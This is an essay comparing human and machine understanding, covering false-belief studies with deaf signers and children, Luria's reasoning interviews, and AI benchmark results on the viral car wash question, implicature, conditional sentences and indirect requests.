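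At first, the older signers, who had learned an early form of the language, used few signs for mental states and failed the picture test. Younger signers, who had learned a fuller form, did better. *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) reports that two years later many of the older signers had picked up ways of talking about mental states and could pass. They already had more than 20 years of social experience, so two more years are unlikely to explain the change. But they had learned the new signs by mixing with younger signers, so the study cannot separate the effect of the signs from that of the conversations. The gain was also limited, since five of the six signers in Gagne and Coppola's experiment had taken the cookie and matchbox tasks ten years earlier and had not improved.

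Experiments with children give firmer evidence of cause. *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003) describes three training sessions for three-year-olds. Some talked with an adult about both how deceptive objects looked and what they really were. Others practised sentences in which a verb such as "say" or "think" is followed by another clause. Both groups improved on false-belief tasks, but children who handled the deceptive objects without any talk did not.

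A sentence like "Miriam said that she baked the bread" is true if Miriam said so, even if she bought the bread. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, argue that such sentences give children a way to represent a mistaken belief, because the whole sentence can be true when the clause inside it is false. They followed 258 American preschoolers, and by the end of the school year understanding these sentences was the main direct predictor of false-belief reasoning. Vocabulary and the ability to hold back an obvious answer also contributed. Children may not need this grammar in every language, since studies of children learning Cantonese have not found that they must master it before they can reason about false beliefs.

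Deafness itself does not seem to be the cause. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews a study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal that compared deaf children from signing and non-signing homes. Those who had signed at home from early on passed an average of 2.73 out of three false-belief tasks, about the same as hearing preschoolers. Those who learned to sign later averaged 1.44, although teachers rated the two groups' current language about equally. Deaf children with hearing parents also improved with training, going from 1.15 to 2.08 on a three-point measure in a six-week programme that used thought bubbles.

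### Acquiring an ability or learning to use it

Begby doubts that the homesigners lack a theory of mind. They make eye contact before gesturing, and they repeat or change a gesture when the other person seems not to understand. Begby thinks people who communicate like this must have some sense of what others know. Begby also points out that half the Spanish speakers failed each task or did worse, although typically developing five-year-olds usually pass such tests. It is hard to believe that adults who work, trade and raise families understand other people less well than preschoolers do. Begby calls the Spanish speakers' results a control-group failure that would invalidate the experiment.

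This is a good reason not to call the homesigners mind-blind. Gagne and Coppola allow that a test that does not require a deliberate answer might reveal an understanding that theirs missed. They suggest that relatives and neighbours who know a person well fill in the gaps, so homesigners rarely need to make this kind of prediction in everyday life. Noticing that someone has not understood is also easier than working out what a mistaken person will do next. Begby's objection does not apply to the training experiments, so language probably helps with false-belief tasks even if the Nicaraguan adults' scores are a poor measure of their abilities.

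Language could help people reason about false beliefs without creating the ability to do so. In *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding*, Roby and Scott (2016) defend the mentalistic view that infants can represent false beliefs in their first year, and argue that social experience teaches people to use this ability. They suggest that someone who often talks about what others think learns to watch for relevant clues, infer beliefs from them, recall those beliefs later and resist answering with what is true. Pyers similarly says that an implicit understanding develops early and that people need advanced language to use it productively.

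The evidence comes from tests that don't ask infants any questions. In some, infants look towards the place where a person with a false belief would search, or look longer when the person searches elsewhere. In others, they help someone in a way that fits the person's false belief. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers two characters who each opened a box for someone who wanted a toy. If the characters had not seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that used to hold the wanted toy. They seemed to judge the character by what it was trying to do, even though it failed.

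Other laboratories have had trouble repeating some of these results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found that 18-month-olds had no clear expectation of what a mistaken person would do, and suggested that children this age might track who knows something without tracking what a mistaken person believes. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) reports that a well-known looking test does not reliably lead two-year-olds to predict an action. In the largest test, which was also simpler, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) measured whether people's eye movements differ when they watch someone who knows where an object is and someone who does not. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* reports that the eye movements of 703 adults did differ, but those of 521 toddlers did not differ in the way the researchers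 had predicted. Infants may still have the ability, but the looking tests are weaker evidence for it than they once seemed.

Roby and Scott predicted that social experience would matter even in tests without questions, and some evidence supports this. In one study that Meristo and Surian review, toddlers watched a cat chase a mouse that changed its hiding place while the cat was away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first to where the cat should have expected the mouse. None of the ten with hearing loss did, although the groups did equally well when the cat was not mistaken. Roby (2018) found that two-and-a-half-year-olds anticipated a mistaken person's actions better if their parents used more words such as "think" and "understand". But these results would also make sense if conversation creates the ability earlier than psychologists used to believe, so they do not show which account is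 right.

### Which experience matters

The homesigners had spent decades living in bodies, working for a living and dealing with other people every day, which is experience that machines are often said to lack. If Gagne and Coppola's result holds, this was enough for them to work out what another person sees, but not to pass these tests of predicting what a mistaken person will do. That counts against the idea that more experience of any sort will produce understanding. The experience claim can still be true if the homesigners were missing experience of language, and especially of talk about what people think, which large language models have had a great deal of.

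The result is just as awkward for the claim that human and machine understanding differ in kind if that claim rests only on machines' lack of a body or a social life, because the people who failed had both. Both may still be necessary, since everyone who passed had them as well as a language, and no group of people has had language alone. The mentalistic account also provides another argument for a difference in kind. If conversation helps children use an ability they already have, it might not help a system that never had that ability.

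### Bears nobody had seen

Luria, a Soviet psychologist, faced a similar question about having an ability and using it when he interviewed farmers in remote Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. He told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. Then he asked what colour the bears there were. Many who had never been to school declined to answer. One said he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place has its own animals. Farmers with even a little schooling usually drew the conclusion. Luria thought schooling and new forms of work had changed how people reasoned as well as what they knew.

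Later psychologists asked whether the unschooled farmers were unable or unwilling to draw the conclusion. A man who says that he has never been there and so cannot tell has reasoned well from the premise that people should speak only about what they have seen. His answer also follows Grice's maxim of Quality, under which speakers should say only what they have evidence for. The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner argued in 1977 that pupils learn to treat such puzzles as a special kind of talk, in which they reason only from the words in front of them. On this view, the farmers did not realize that Luria was tacitly asking them to take his word for the facts and say what followed.

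In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported a test of this idea in Brazil. Adults with little or no schooling reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the researchers told them the premises were about a distant planet. A change of setting could hardly have taught them logic, so at least part of the earlier difficulty must have come from how people interpreted the question. The same may be true of some of the Spanish speakers in Nicaragua, although the practice rounds and payments make it less likely.

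### Misunderstanding in both directions

Luria and the farmers may have misread each other. In 2012 the British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people also misread each other, because their experience of the world differs. He called this the "double empathy problem". Psychologists had usually explained such misunderstandings by a deficit in the autistic person, partly because of results like those from the Sally and Anne test.

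Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with 72 adults, who passed a story along chains of eight people. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. The autistic chains kept about as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost more. Milton's proposal predicted this, whereas a deficit in autistic people should have made the all-autistic chains the worst. But with only three chains of each type, one or two poor storytellers could have made a large difference.

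A larger experiment by Crompton and colleagues, published in 2025, had 311 participants and found no significant difference between the three types of chain. It therefore did not replicate the mixed chains' disadvantage, which was the main evidence for a mismatch. The autistic chains again did as well as the others, which is still evidence against a general communication deficit. However, most of what people pass on in such a chain is stated outright, so both experiments provide little evidence about how well autistic and non-autistic people understand what the other group leaves unsaid.

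## The car wash question put to models and people

Most of the people described so far either lacked a fact or knew it but did not think of it. In February 2026, a question that requires only common knowledge spread online. A user of the social network Mastodon wrote, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

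The question does not include the car's location. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay on the newsletter site Substack, uses Grice's maxims to explain why the omission should not matter. A speaker who mentions nothing unusual can expect the hearer to assume that the car is with its owner and can be driven. If the car were already at the car wash, a cooperative speaker would have said so.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

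Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 correctly chose "drive" on the first try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right.

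Most of the wrong answers gave the same two reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer for the strange reason that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but recommended walking each time. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still answered "walk".

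Many readers objected that people would fail too. To test this, the company had Rapidata, a firm that collects human judgements, give 10,000 people the same question and the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but the scores in the same article show that it beats 46, because the other seven were right at least eight times out of ten.

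Opper had a commercial reason to make the models' failures look serious, because the article recommends giving models better context, which the company sells. But Opper also published the data from every run, and the human score was lower than Wunderlich had expected.

The failure is evidently common among people, but a quick choice between two buttons can't show why they failed, and nobody asked them for their reasons. If everyone who paid attention chose "drive" and all the errors came from careless tapping, 57% of the participants must have tapped at random, since half of the random taps would have been right. That seems like a lot. Some people may have imagined that the car was already at the car wash, and others may have thought only about the distance, as the models apparently did.

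The human and machine percentages also measure different things. GPT-5 was right in seven out of ten runs, so its answer varied between runs. The 71.5% comes from one answer per person, and it would be the same if 71.5% of people always said "drive" and the rest never did. The models, unlike the people, also had to write down their reasoning. The figures compare performance under particular conditions and are much weaker evidence of competence.

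### Why "drive" may be a lucky answer

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct answer is ambiguous. A model may answer "drive" because it has registered that the car must be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe recommendation whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive.

To tell them apart, one can remove the unstated requirement and ask again. Suppose that the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The first model now says "walk", and the second still says "drive". Li and colleagues turn this into a measure called selectivity:

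S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the requirement is removed. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0. A model that always says "drive" when the car has to be there, and never otherwise, has a selectivity of 1. The balanced score, (1 + S)/2, converts selectivity to the scale of ordinary accuracy, where the model that always says "drive" gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

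The researchers built a set of 100 such pairs, CORE-100, in which the two versions differ by only one or a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. In July 2026, they gave each version seven times to each of ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 took account of the requirement every time it applied, but also chose the same action in 18% of trials where the requirement did not apply. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is 0.91.

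| | Requirement applies (p_A) | Requirement removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the questions where the requirement applies, but fourth on the balanced score. GPT-5.4 scored 92%, but it chose the more cautious action in almost a third of the cases that did not call for it. All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present, so the usual scoring method overstated how well every model did.

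Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, but the raters had an advantage. They were 22 trained and paid volunteers, and their answers also decided which items went into the test. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five people who judged each version agreed on the action, and if the preferred action changed between the versions. The raters' p_A therefore could not fall below 0.8 or their p_R rise above 0.2, so their selectivity had to be at least 0.6. GPT-5.4 scored just above that minimum. A new group of people would probably score below 0.867, and it is hard to say how many of the models they would beat.

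The viral question itself is apparently not among the 100. The researchers list the scenarios that failed the human checks even after a rewrite, and that list includes the label the viral question had in their earlier set of questions. They don't say which check it failed. The raters may have disagreed with each other, which would fit the divided answers that Rapidata collected, or they may only have found the wording unnatural.

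Selectivity also treats two different mistakes as equal. Someone who walks to the car wash to get their car washed will fail, whereas someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card and wastes only a little petrol. Li and colleagues excluded scenarios in which raters found both actions acceptable, but they describe the remaining answers as everyday preferences. A model with a high p_R may therefore give fussy advice without being confused. The measure is still useful for its main purpose, because a model that recommends driving in both cases has given no evidence that it took the car into account.

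When models missed a requirement, it was usually of the car wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination. The ten models averaged 73% correct on this type when the requirement applied, compared with 92% or more on other types, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The pattern was similar on HOB, a broader set of 500 prompts by the same researchers, where 14 models averaged 61.5% on requirements of this type and between 82% and 93% on the others.

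But scores varied widely around the averages. On the CORE-100 items of this type, Llama 4 Scout was right 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. So at least some language models can account for the need to bring the car. Anyone who used the viral failure to argue for a fixed limit on what language models can do would have to explain the two perfect scores.

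### What happens as the car wash moves further away

Li and colleagues also looked at how strongly models preferred one answer to the other. They used seven models whose developers have released the weights, which made it possible to read off the probability of each answer directly. Their score is

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where d is the distance to the destination. A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for the car wash, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

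The car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but it was lower by a roughly constant amount. In symbols, s for the car wash is about s for the coffee shop plus δ, where δ is negative. If the requirement alone determined the answer, the model would favour driving as firmly at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres, and the car wash curve would be a flat line below zero. None of the seven models produced a flat line.

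The model Qwen3-32B is a typical case. For a coffee shop 10 metres away its score was 8.4, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For a car wash at the same distance the score was 4.9, or about 130 to 1. Mentioning the car wash greatly lowered the odds of walking, but not nearly enough to change the answer. The model began to favour driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

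GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving in every version of the question at the original distance. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, only about 2.5 to 1 even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to make it favour driving to the car wash. That preference for driving still grew with distance. Li and colleagues conclude that in these models the requirement shifts the preference but does not determine it.

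When Opper put the question to GPT-OSS-120B, however, it was right in only one of ten runs. Li and colleagues measured the model's preference when it had to answer without writing anything first, while Opper required it to give its reasoning. The two tests also worded the question differently. The curves therefore show the models' immediate preferences, and a model that works through the problem in writing may do better or worse.

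The curves cover only seven models, and nobody measured one for people, so they cannot show a difference in kind, with machines weighing up associations and people grasping a reason. A curve for a group of people would slope too, since 28.5% of Rapidata's participants chose to walk 50 metres and presumably few of them would choose to walk 10 kilometres. That slope would not show how any one person decides, because each person might either notice the requirement and drive at every distance, or miss it and go by distance alone. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people at many distances and record how sure they were or how long they hesitated, since someone who always said "drive" might still hesitate longer at 10 metres.

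### Knowledge that goes unused

Models that recommend walking can usually explain how a car wash works. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues call the failure salience bias, in which a prominent detail such as a distance leads the model to start calculating and overlook what the task requires. Their study used 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, surrounded by numbers that encourage planning. The impossible steps include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.

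Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. Eight of the 12 did so in less than 30%, and models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had failed, and rewrote those it had handled correctly until the problem was harder to spot, so these percentages do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in daily use. They also did not test people, so it is unknown how many would miss the same problems.

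Some models noticed the problem and carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did with 44% of the requests. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the answers were right, which they take as evidence that the models had the knowledge and that the wording of the task suppressed it. The evidence is good for these cases, but they are the easiest ones, because the models had already shown that they saw the problem. Depending on the model, 29% to 60% of the answers never mentioned the problem, and the researchers did not repeat the test with those.

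In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested the same idea more directly in a smaller experiment. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question with different instructions, 20 times each, and put the car wash 100 metres away. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. When given a description of the user that mentioned her Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it recommended driving six times. When told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, with no added facts about the car, it recommended driving 17 times. All 17 answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there.

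The model also corrected 19 of the 20 wrong answers it had given without instructions when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. That question gives most of the answer away, but it adds no information about cars. Like the people who heard the laundry passage without its title, the model had the relevant knowledge but had not used it. However, those people knew they had not understood, while the model confidently recommended walking, more like the readers who took a wrestler for a prisoner.

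The order in which a model writes things seems to matter. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the same four-step instructions. When those steps were embedded in a commercial interview coach's much longer instructions, it was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. In one run it opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. Jo attributes the errors to instructions to lead with specifics, which encourage the model to commit to an answer before reasoning. This is plausible, since a model predicts each word from the words before it, including its own. But the long instructions differed from the short ones in many other ways, and the experiment did not test these differences separately.

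Such improvements are open to the same doubt as a correct answer, because instructions that make a model more cautious about everything will raise its score on any test where caution is always right. Li and colleagues tried three sets of instructions on four models, using both versions of their questions. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, a small gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke the goal into steps. When told to list the necessary conditions first, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same where a requirement applied, but it applied absent requirements about 5 percentage points more often.

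A fourth instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then applied requirements that the question did not have 31 percentage points more often than before. An AI grader made a similar mistake. When the researchers told it which requirement a pair of questions was about, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without that requirement.

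Neither Jo nor Wu and colleagues included questions with the requirement removed. Every request in the salience study contained an impossibility, so a model that objected to everything would have done very well. The large gains that Wu and colleagues got from telling two models to check feasibility first may therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to object to any request. Jo's result is somewhat less open to this doubt, because the model's statements of the task show that it was taking the car into account when it answered correctly.

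These results rule out the explanation that the models failed because their training left out facts about cars. Someone who holds that human and machine understanding differ only in experience can still say that the models lacked practice in checking what a goal requires, and that further training could provide it. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 under the same instructions, which fits this view, but the experiments do not show what changed between the two models.

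### Newer models and a question they may have read about

Whether a model answers correctly often depends on whether it reasons at length first. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, collected 89 answers from consumer chat services between March and May, asking a shorter version of the question once in each new chat. The models recommended driving in 55 of them. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer word for word when extended reasoning was off, and all but GPT-5.4 were right when it was on.

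Longer reasoning did not always help. In April, DeepSeek R1's reasoning reached the right answer but then classed the question as a riddle, and its reply told the user to walk. In May, its reasoning still raised the possibility of a riddle, but its reply recommended driving. Horrocks attributes the change to an update. It could equally be chance, because each result comes from a single run, and many models changed their answers in Opper's repeated runs without any update.

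No systematic results on the car wash question seem to have appeared for the models of autumn 2026, and simply repeating the question now would prove little. When Opper later had models discuss it, one supported its answer by citing published reports of which models pass. A model trained or searching the web after February 2026 may recall or look up the answer instead of working it out. Pairs of new questions, one with the requirement and one without, would be a better test.

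The nearest evidence comes from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, which describes more than 200 everyday multiple-choice trick questions involving space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and the project's introduction gives 81.9% for Claude Fable, the top model when it was written. The website Tabbit reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% by September 2026. Nine people are too few to show that models have overtaken the average person, but the best models no longer clearly trail people on such questions. The scores measure only accuracy, so they do not show how often a model finds a catch in a question that has none.

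## How models handle implied meaning and what more training changes

If human and machine understanding differ only in experience, more training should bring models closer to people. The car wash question is too recent to test this prediction well, but researchers have tested language models on implicature for several years and can compare models with different amounts and kinds of training.

### When "I have to work" means no

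In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges from a public collection, each with an indirect reply that means yes or no. For example, Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers, "I have to work." The researchers gave a model two versions of each exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and counted the answer as correct if the model assigned the right version a higher probability. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were unavailable, they checked which word the model produced. Guessing would score 50%, and the 20 people who took the test averaged 86.2%.

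Pretraining alone left models not far above chance. GPT-3 scored 57.7%, or 68.7% when the prompt included five solved examples. BlenderBot, a much smaller model trained on dialogue, scored 53.4%. The best results came from models that developers had tuned on many tasks, with a separate instruction for each example. GPT-4, which Ruis and colleagues put in this group, scored 81.8%, and 86.5% when the prompt showed it how to reason before answering, which closed the gap with the average person on this test. Models kept getting one exchange wrong, in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the prompt, but it got five of the six right when it wrote out its reasoning.

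Companies kept the details of their training secret, so most of these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The best evidence comes from two versions of a model from the company Cohere that differed only in whether they had instruction tuning. Without examples, the tuned version scored 60.2% and the other 58.5%. With five solved examples, they scored 75.4% and 65.1%. A single example was enough to raise the tuned version to 72.8%, and examples with random answers worked about as well as those with correct ones. One example is unlikely to teach a model about implicature, so it probably just showed the model what form the answer should take. If so, the tuned version's score without examples understated its competence.

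### What each stage of training adds

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced an understanding of implicature. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, questioned this with a test that requires more than a yes-or-no answer. Each item pairs a question with two suitable replies. For example, a colleague leaving work on a Friday asks, "Are you going to the gym?" In one reply, the speaker says yes and admits to slacking off lately. The other reply is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is frank and the second is a joke. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

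GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept the 650 items they all approved, about half of the total. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the tested models' explanations out of ten by comparing them with the references. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged about 6 after pretraining. Scores rose after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and again, generally to 8 or more, after preference optimisation, which trains the model on choices between answers.

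GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different training stages. For the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, an open model, it chose the fine-tuned model's explanation over the pretrained model's 73.1% of the time, and the preference-trained model's over the fine-tuned model's 80.2% of the time. The exception was the 32-billion-weight version, whose pretrained model beat the fine-tuned one in 56.7% of comparisons, though the preference-trained model still beat both.

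These results fit the experience claim, but they may exaggerate the gain in understanding. Preference optimisation teaches a model to write answers that judges like, so some of the improvement may be in how well it explains a reply it already understood. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4.1's marks, but they were rating the same explanations. No people did the task, so the models' scores can't be compared with human performance.

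Size and the amount of text also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), averaged 6.48, while the larger OLMo-2-7B, trained on 4 trillion, averaged 6.13. More text may have made up for the smaller network, although the two models' texts probably differed in quality too. Of two Llama 3.1 models pretrained on the same text, the one with 70 billion weights won 66% of comparisons against the smaller one. That difference is hard to explain by experience alone, so a defender of the strict experience claim would have to restrict it to networks that are large enough.

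Yu and colleagues also repeated the yes-or-no test on newer models that had only been pretrained. The largest OLMo-2 model scored 75.5%, about 11 points below people but well above GPT-3, which has more than five times as many weights. Part of the improvement could come from memorization, since the exchanges and their answers have been online for years and may have been in the newer models' training text. Memorization is less likely to explain the results on the paired replies, because those replies were new, although the situations came from published tests.

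### Mowing the lawn and finding the pizza

A model that always looks for a hidden meaning will do well in the yes-or-no test. The word "if" is harder, because people add to its meaning in some sentences and not in others. Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" will normally expect no money if they don't mow it, because people strengthen "if" to "if and only if". Logically, the sentence rules out only mowing the lawn and getting nothing, so they might still earn the money by tidying a room. But when people hear "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", they usually understand that the pizza is there whether anyone is hungry or not. Both sentences have the logical form p → q, where p is the condition and q is the result, but the lawn sentence conveys p ↔ q and the pizza sentence conveys q.

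Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish and 25 models interpret conditional sentences. In the most important questions, the condition was false. In one example, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and he has not mowed it. Based on what Mary says, did he get the money? The expected answer is no. In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. Is there pizza? The expected answer is yes. People gave the expected answer about 88% of the time for sentences like the lawn example and 57% for sentences like the pizza example.

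Most models followed one of two patterns:

- Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the logical meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer 11% of the time for lawn sentences and 3% for pizza sentences. Since the expected answers were opposites, it was presumably answering that Mary's words left both matters open.
- Eight models, including Llama 3.3, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o-mini, read "if" as "only if" everywhere. Llama 3.3 scored 97% on lawn sentences but 17% on pizza sentences.

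Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 were less consistent, and Falcon 7B tended to answer yes to everything. The last of the 25, a small model called DistilBERT, got nothing right.

As with the car wash pairs, the useful measure is how much the answer changes between the two cases. Assuming that everyone who missed the pizza inference had read "if" as "only if", people used that reading 45 percentage points more often for lawn sentences than for pizza sentences, while Llama 3.3 used it only 14 points more often. Newer or more capable models did not do better overall. GPT-4o kept to logic while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not, and neither training for reasoning nor the type of network predicted the scores. The tests took place in October and November 2025, so later models may behave differently.

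The models that kept to logic may still have understood Mary. The question asked what was true based on what she said, and a model trained on many logic problems may have treated it as another one. Luria's farmers did the opposite when they declined to reason from his words alone. However, the people in the study mostly did not take the same question as a logic problem, so the models still missed how people normally understand it. Morosi and colleagues attribute the literal readings to the models' lack of contact with real situations. Their experiment did not vary such contact, and differences in training on logic could explain the results equally well.

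People's answers also varied. They missed the pizza inference 43% of the time, and an earlier study of English speakers found a similar rate. Some people may have read "only if" throughout, as Llama 3.3 did, but the averages would not show it.

### Judging a reply and writing one

Someone who asks how old the current king of France is assumes that France has a king. A good reply corrects that assumption. Recognizing the correction in another person's reply is easier than noticing and correcting the false assumption oneself. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares these two abilities in language models.

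One task used German questions that contained false assumptions about politically sensitive subjects. Models either answered the questions or judged whether an answer had accepted the assumption. Another task, also in German, was about choosing the word that suits what the listener already knows, such as "the sun" instead of "a sun". Models either filled in a missing word from two options or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate.

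| Task | Model | Judging | Producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions | Mistral-7B | 38% | 10% |
| False assumptions | GPT-4o | 63% | 38% |
| Word choice | Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| Word choice | GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| Word choice | GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| Word choice | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Word choice | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

On a second set of false assumptions, GPT-4o's scores were close, at 78% for judging and 84% for producing. Results from a third task, on logical deduction, are harder to interpret because several models did not answer in the required format. Qwen-3-8B scored zero for both judging and producing for this reason.

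The comparison on false assumptions favours judging, because the judge's instructions stated the false assumption, while a model answering the question had to spot it. The word-choice comparison is fairer, since both roles involve choosing between two options. The gap there was clearest when the context called for "the". Many models tended to write "a" whatever the context, although they could tell it was wrong in a finished sentence.

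People show a similar split. A 2012 study by Marc Bornstein and Charleene Hendricks, cited by Sieker and Zarrieß, covered more than 100,000 young children in 16 developing countries and found that children typically understand more than they can say. The comparison with models is loose, because young children often don't yet have the words, whereas the models were given both options, and because no people took the same tests in both roles. The split is therefore poor evidence that human and machine understanding differ in kind, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on word choice.

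### Hints to an assistant

Models that act on a user's behalf have to act on a hint as well as understand it. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, October 2026) reports how email assistants performed when requests were rewritten as hints, needs or observations while the task stayed the same. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, accuracy in answering questions about emails fell by only 3.2 points from 92.8%. It fell by 10.7 points from 90.7% on workplace email tasks, and by 22.4 points from 52.7% on conversations that required a series of actions. In those conversations, the model's main error was leaving out necessary actions, and it did not take significantly more wrong ones.

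Indirectness is probably not the only cause, because formal wording lowered the two action scores by 12.2 and 13.9 points, although a formal request can still state exactly what the user wants. Formal wording also made the model take no action on 12.2% of the workplace tasks, up from 0.4%. No people did these tasks, so it is unclear how much a human assistant would have missed.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had checked that each rewritten request still asked for the same thing. This suggests that recognising what a hint asks for is easier than acting on it, although different models did the two tasks.

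*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more indirect and fragmentary. They also more often left the model to infer what action the user wanted, and this increase of 14.9 percentage points was the largest change in the study. Users have evidently learned from experience too, and a test written in 2023 may no longer resemble the way people talk to models.

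### Reading too much into a question

Models can also find meanings that the speaker did not intend. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father asks a daughter who is playing a game. When a panicked student asks worried classmates, the question implies that the student hasn't done the homework. Models chose among five interpretations, each suited to some situation.

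On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%. The 12 models scored between 45% for the lowest and 67% for OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 scored 62%. Asking models to explain their choice before giving it made little difference. But the method exaggerates the gap between people and models. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which raises the human average, as it did for the car wash pairs. They also picked the difficult items partly because models and people disagreed about them.

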